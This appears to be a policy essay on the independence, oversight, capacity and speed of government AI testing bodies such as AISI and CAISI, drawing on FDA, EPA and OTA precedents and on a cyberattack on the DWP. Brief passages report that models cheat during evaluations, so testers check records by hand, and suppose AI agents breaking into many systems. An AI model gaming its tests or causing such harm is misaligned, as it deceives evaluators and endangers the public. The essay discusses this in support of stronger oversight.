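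Former company staff can bring their old employers' assumptions to a testing body, even when they aren't thinking about their next job. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for AISI, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalled expecting most useful safety research to happen inside the developers. He later decided that this was "a bad take" and partly blamed his "AI lab blinders". He thought that groupthink and easy access to the newest models drew company researchers towards a narrow set of strategies. A testing body staffed entirely from those companies could report every result honestly and still neglect questions that the companies had never asked. Hiring from universities, the security services and public health would reduce that risk more than any rule about owning shares.

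Testers who depend on voluntary access have another reason to be gentle, since a developer that dislikes a report can delay access to its next model. Joint research adds to the dependence. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, so the same scientist could write a paper with DeepMind's staff and then evaluate DeepMind's model. Different people should do the two jobs. In the US, CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover both research and testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The agreements therefore also serve political aims, and CAISI tests on terms that both the companies and the administration have shaped.

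### Has anyone softened a finding?

No public evidence shows that a politician or a company has made AISI or CAISI change a result. For AISI, there is some evidence that this has not happened. The institute has reported serious weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, and developers kept giving it models. It lost access in September because of a White House request. AISI leaves names out of its trends report, which spares individual companies embarrassment, but it has named them in many other reports.

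CAISI's record is harder to judge because so little of it is public. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed weaknesses found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because its staff is smaller, or it may have reported them through classified channels. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that during the dispute over export controls, Anthropic quoted CAISI's researchers as agreeing that the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That may be true, since strong safeguards can still have weaknesses. But the pause meant that a company could advertise CAISI's praise while outsiders had no CAISI report to compare with it.

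A government can also mislead readers without altering any findings, by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a testing body evaluates 20 models and finds serious problems in five, and officials block three of those five reports. Readers then see 17 accurate reports, two of which describe serious problems, and conclude that about 12% of models have them, when the true figure is 25%. CAISI's record does not fit a simple pattern of officials suppressing unwelcome findings, because findings of Chinese propaganda, which would have suited the administration, reportedly disappeared as well.

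The best check on a testing body's independence is for a second body to test the same model separately and for both to publish their results. AISI and CAISI already test many of the same models, so systematic differences between their results would soon show, but only if both are free to report them.

### Who checks the testers?

A testing body that neither ministers nor companies can control still has to answer to somebody, usually the legislature in a democracy. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce, for which it had just questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Business and Trade Committee, 2026, *Oral evidence*). AISI did not confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date in the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. The committee's chair wrote to AISI's director on 7 September, "This is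 not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

AISI had some excuse. Burnham had abolished its parent department that July, and its new director, Henry de Zoete, was appointed only in August, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. But arranging a meeting does not take two months, and in November AISI's directors got a letter to the prime minister and made it public within a day. An institute that depends on ministers for its existence and budget will naturally attend to them first.

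AISI has no statutory duty to report to Parliament. In a 2025 letter, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses updated on its work, but he left the post that September. By convention, civil servants who appear before a committee speak on behalf of their ministers, which puts AISI's director in an awkward position if an MP asks whether a minister ignored a warning. The head of a separate statutory body could answer on that body's behalf.

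The American letters had a similar weakness. A single senator, or the senior minority member of a House committee, can ask an official for reasons but cannot compel an answer. Normally only a committee's majority can do that, and in 2026 the president's party controlled both chambers.

### Two offices that lost their protection

The Office of Technology Assessment had almost every protection an advisory body could have against political pressure. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise its own committees on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its board, and its director had a six-year term. These protections worked in 1984, when the office published a paper doubting that President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence could shield the population. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but outside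 reviewers supported the paper and the office refused.

In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to show that Congress could cut its own spending, so it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. The office closed that September, though it still exists in law because Congress never repealed the statute. Some Republicans had thought it biased, and others complained that its studies often took well over a year and arrived after the votes they should have informed. Members of both parties respected its careful neutrality, but few were willing to fight for its budget.

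The Environmental Protection Agency's research office lost its independence another way, through reorganization. It had 1,540 posts and ten facilities and was designed to be insulated from politics, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *EPA's research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off*. In July 2025 the agency announced that it was closing the office and creating a smaller one inside the administrator's office. EHN's *EPA plan to dismantle research office raises alarm about politicizing science* relayed that Senate appropriators called the plan "appalling" and ordered a halt. The committee's instruction did not have the force of law, and the new office opened in October (Willson, Bogardus and Borst, 2025, *EPA finalizes reorganization of research office*).

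The agency's stated aim was to connect research more closely with the rules it supports. Republicans on the House science committee argued that scientists and rule-writers would talk earlier and duplicate less work. These are real advantages, and CAISI's move towards the White House has a similar rationale.

A 2026 hearing, described in Nextgov's *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026), showed more clearly how political control can affect research. Maureen Gwinn, the EPA's top science official, had written a memo setting out a "no surprises" policy that required scientific work to have the support of "appropriate political leadership". She confirmed that the policy was meant to keep research in line with the administration's priorities, and that some projects had been delayed. When asked whether science at the agency had improved or declined,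 she said it was too early to tell.

One campaign group counted 61 peer-reviewed studies by the agency's scientists from January to early May 2026, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 180, a little over half the 2024 figure. Staff cuts probably explain part of the drop. But the memo shows how political control can work without anyone rewriting a result. If scientists need approval to begin a study, some studies that would have produced unwelcome findings will never be done.

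### Four protections

| Protection | Against politicians | Against companies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | Ministers cannot abolish or move the body alone | Little help, unless the act includes rights of access | The legislature keeps the act and cuts the money |
| Fixed term for the director | A dismissal needs a legal reason | Can include a ban on joining a developer afterwards | The law sets no limits on dismissal |
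| Duty to publish | Blocked reports become visible | A company cannot quote only the praise | Officials use the security exception too freely |
| Separate funding | A hostile annual budget does less damage | A compulsory levy leaves companies no choice about paying | Companies bargain over the levy |

In the United States, a fixed term protects an official from dismissal less than it appears to. The Senate must approve the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main public health agency. Yet in August 2025 the White House dismissed Susan Monarez from that post after less than a month because she was not "aligned with" the president's agenda, according to Michigan Public (2025). Congress could limit dismissals by law, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such limits for the single director of a powerful consumer finance agency. Judges might be more lenient with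 CAISI because it only tests and advises, but the body's design should not rely on that.

Separate funding is the clearest example of how protecting a testing body from politicians can expose it to pressure from companies. If developers paid for the body through a fee they negotiated with it, they could pressure it by threatening to withhold payment. A levy that legislators set for several years at a time would avoid most of this problem. It would also have helped the Office of Technology Assessment, whose opponents needed to win only one budget vote to end its funding.

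A duty to publish would most directly address what happened to CAISI. The body would list every evaluation in a public register when the evaluation starts, then publish either the findings or a notice that it was withholding them and why. Officials could still withhold instructions for a cyberattack, but they could not hide that a report existed. Legislators with security clearance should receive the withheld version, since officials could otherwise cite "national security" to hide anything embarrassing. The House bill would establish CAISI in law and give it more money, but as Transformer describes it, the bill would mainly let CAISI continue its current work with more stability. Congress would need to add the publication duty to prevent another pause.

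Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility already combines several of these protections. Under a 2011 act, it must produce the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. It has a legal right to the government's information and a duty to publish, and the chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Its staff still work closely with Treasury officials every day. A similar act for AISI would let its director keep writing to the prime minister. It would also give MPs a say in who the director is, and might help them get their meetings sooner.

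## Can governments act fast enough?

An act to protect AISI in this way would probably take Parliament at least a year. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Governments can do some things that quickly, but they need years to write a law.

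| Task | Dated example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's next model | Google DeepMind, autumn 2026 | About two weeks |
| A first evaluation | Kimi K3: released 16 July 2026, assessed 23 July | 7 days |
| A presidential scheme | Executive Order 14409: signed 2 June 2026, framework ready by 4 August | 9 weeks |
| A senior appointment | EU AI Office's scientific adviser: applications closed December 2024, post still empty the next autumn | At least 9 months |
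| An American agency rule | The usual procedure | A year or more |
| A British act | Online safety: white paper April 2019, act October 2023, first main duties March 2025 | Almost 6 years |
| An EU law | AI Act: proposed April 2021, in force August 2024, model rules enforceable August 2026 | Over 5 years |

The EU's slow legislative process gave it time to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. The Commission's proposal came 19 months before the release of ChatGPT and had no such rules. The Council and Parliament added them during the negotiations. If they had finished in a year, the Act would have covered recruitment software but had no rules for frontier models.

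Governments also need much less time to use a power than to acquire it. The Commission sent developers its first formal questions 22 days after its enforcement powers began. The Trump administration used existing export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. The administration took nine weeks to finish its testing framework (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

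If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow by about 16% during a 30-day test and 34-fold during two years of work on a bill. The trend may well not last that long, but a capability that the first draft of a bill names as dangerous could still be commonplace by the time the bill becomes law.

### Four models in seven weeks

Suppose each of Google's four models had gone through a 30-day test before release. That is the most the American framework allows, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggested that developers consider whether to allow for it in their release dates. The tests would have taken 120 days of testing in a period of 49 days, so two or three would have been running at any one time:

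4 × 30 ÷ 49 ≈ 2.4

Other developers were releasing models too. Artificial Analysis published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a day before those for Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth Google model. If five leading developers kept up Google's pace, about 12 tests would run at once. The table below is based on eight full-time specialists per test, which is a guess, but a reasonable one for a test that covers hacking, biology, safeguards and the model's behaviour.

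| | Tests at once | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Google alone, 30 days for each model | 2.4 | 20 |
| Five developers at Google's pace | 12 | 98 |
| The same five, with a 5-day check for half the models | 7 | 57 |

Testing all five developers' models would take nearly all of AISI's roughly 100 technical staff, leaving almost nobody to do research, build new tests or cover absences. The EU AI Office's safety unit, with about 40 people, could handle two developers, and CAISI, with 20 to 30, could handle one. The institutes could divide the models between them, but then no institute would check another's results.

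These figures overstate the load in a typical year, because Google's seven weeks were unusually busy and most developers release models less often. Many new models are also only small improvements. Neon scored just one point more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' overall index, so a short check might have been enough. But a model's average can rise slightly while a single skill improves a lot, and Neon was five points ahead on one test of visual reasoning when both models ran at the same setting. Testers should therefore do a quick check of the dangerous skills to decide whether to run a full test.

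### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Shorter tests would let the same staff examine more models, but people may make worse decisions when rushing to meet a deadline. The best evidence on this comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return it promises to decide on most applications by a deadline, which was initially 12 months for an ordinary drug and later ten. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients gain from faster reviews, since people can die waiting for a drug that works.

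Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether rushing to meet review deadlines led the FDA to approve more dangerous drugs. They compared drugs it approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

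The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had errors too. He published new figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported as 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The FDA also replied that its deadlines were guidelines that managers could let reviewers miss.

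Review deadlines affected when the FDA made decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals peaked in the twelfth month under a 12-month deadline, and in the tenth month after the deadline moved to ten months. Among 337 new drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved near a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and about seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals were rare, so the second figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 32.

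Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so another explanation is possible. Reviewers may approve the simple drugs early and argue about the difficult ones until the deadline. The difficult drugs would then have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but acknowledged that they could not rule out such explanations.

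A later study makes this explanation less likely. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods also had more serious side effects, including deaths. There is no obvious reason why difficult drugs should come up for decision just before Christmas, so the rush probably causes some of the harm. If so, abolishing official deadlines would not solve the problem, because people also hurry to meet unofficial ones.

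Deadlines seem to affect the final steps of a drug review most. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers near a deadline cut short their consultations with outside advisers and their work on the label, which tells doctors about the risks. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of having to rush labels at the end. AI testers have similar final steps, since they have to check the records for signs of cheating and write down what the results cannot show. They may have little time left for this as the developer prepares to launch. AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a single model, which would use up almost half of a 30-day window.

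AISI's deadline is harsher than the FDA's because a developer can release its model before AISI finishes testing, while a drug stays off the market until the FDA decides. But unlike the FDA, AISI does not have to approve or reject anything, so its testers can report what they have found and list what they did not finish.

Cohen and colleagues suggested spreading drug approvals more evenly through the year, or using a "holding tank" in which regulators re-examine some drugs from busy periods before final approval (the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* summarises both ideas). Testers cannot control when developers release AI models, but they could repeat the most hurried tests a month after release. If they found a problem then, the developer could still fix a closed model, but it would be too late to fix one whose weights are public.

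### When an AI agent causes an emergency

Some dangerous behaviour will get past any test, so governments must also be able to react quickly after a release. On 12 October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the culture department were working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government wants to be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. His statement included no date, budget or staff numbers for this work.

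The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) acknowledged that an AI incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. In a flood, officials usually have at least a few hours to meet and assign tasks, but an AI agent could break into dozens of systems before they meet. The emergency plan therefore needs to settle beforehand who may disconnect a public service and whom to call at the developer during the night. Experts on a reserve list could help with the investigation, but would probably arrive too late to help in the first few hours.

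*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Richard Wainwright of Okta wanted the government to consider kill switches for AI agents. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks argued that a duty to report incidents would have little effect unless organisations also monitored their agents as they ran. Both companies sell security products, but Baker's point is sound. An emergency plan can't start until somebody notices the emergency, and news of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach Australia's prime minister.

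### Scanning the government's own code

Britain has made more progress in finding software weaknesses before attackers do. Its two pilot programmes with frontier AI found 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (the collections of files that make up a piece of software), or about 2.5 per repository.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first pilot, in which teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan public code. They chose public code partly because they could share it with AI companies without much extra checking. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, and each agent questioned the conclusions of the one before. A staff member then checked the results by hand.

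The teams found 407 weaknesses, some of which they already knew about and had under control. One weakness, in the code for an important digital service, could have let an outsider run a program on the government's system by posting a specially written comment. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anybody had exploited any of the 407.

The AI companies charged £13,000 for this, or about £32 per finding, though the staff time must have cost far more. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them, and that someone still has to fix each real weakness. Faster repairs therefore matter at least as much as faster scans. Narayan said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

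The pilots are good evidence that AI can help defenders, but the first one started with an easier case, public code that developers had already checked carefully before publishing. Older private systems may have more weaknesses, and departments will need to be more careful about showing them to an outside company's model.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Thursday 26 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an attempt to break into its systems. It took a range of online services down as a precaution and confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Payments continued as normal.

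On Monday Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, which he inferred from the speed and nature of the attack. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, pointed out that Burnham did not describe the attack or say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried it out alone. Other government statements that day were more cautious. The case is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do to a government, but fairly good evidence of which parts of a government can act fast.

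The DWP isolated its systems quickly and kept payments going, but restoring services took longer. The website for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, returned after six days, while online services for pensions and disability payments were still down on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

By Monday Burnham had ordered an investigation into the attack, a review of its lessons for other departments and a rapid check of every department's defences. The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A national cyber security plan, which ministers had repeatedly delayed, was due on 9 December.

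Changing the law was the slowest part. The government first promised the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024. The bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not cover government departments like the DWP. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether the bill should cover departments. They could have told departments to follow the 24-hour rule straight away, since they don't need an act of Parliament to instruct their own officials.

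The government had already admitted in January that it could not meet its original goal of protecting all its organisations from known weaknesses by 2030. This matters because the NCSC said that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing did not exploit new kinds of weakness. A department that fixes known weaknesses quickly still protects itself against much of what AI helps attackers do.

### Ways to save time

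Automated testing is the most direct way to reduce specialists' workload. If software and AI models did half the work, each test would need four people instead of eight, and testing the five developers would take 49 specialists instead of 98. Testers could also repeat the routine parts whenever a developer updated its model. But the government's code scans suggest that people would soon struggle to check the output. AISI's staff still read the records of cyber tests by hand because models cheat, and a model that does the checking can also make mistakes. Automation should therefore save more time on running tests than on interpreting them.

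A second remedy is for Parliament to create a power before anybody needs it, such as letting a minister delay a release for 14 days if a test showed that a model had crossed a set threshold. In the invented case of a minister who learned of a dangerous model on day 14 and was still waiting for other departments on day 41, the minister and those departments could have debated a year earlier whether to allow a delay. The power would sometimes delay a harmless model, and two weeks is a long time for a developer whose rivals release a model every fortnight. That risk is acceptable if the threshold concerns attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons, but not if it concerns lesser harms.

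In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers a general power to make emergency regulations at once if existing laws are not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Even during Covid, ministers chose to rely on other laws instead, so it would be unwise to count on this power for AI.

Expiry dates can also keep ordinary rules from becoming outdated, because legislators have to review them. But they are risky when a legislature is busy or divided. In 2015 the US Congress passed a law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, and set it to expire after ten years. The law had wide support in both parties, but it lapsed during a budget dispute on 30 September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. For AI, it would be safer to make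 the duty to submit a model for testing permanent and let only the technical threshold expire. Officials could then update the threshold every year without reopening the argument about whether to require testing.

AI tools could also help the officials who write the rules. In 2025 the British government's Incubator for AI tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool sorts responses by theme, and the government estimated that such tools could save officials 75,000 days of work a year. They would shorten only one stage of lawmaking, because ministers would still have to agree and Parliament would still have to debate the bill. If officials used the tool on a consultation about frontier models, they should not let a developer's model summarise the arguments for and against regulating that developer. They could instead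 run an open model on the government's own computers. It would be some months behind the best closed models, but good enough to sort responses.
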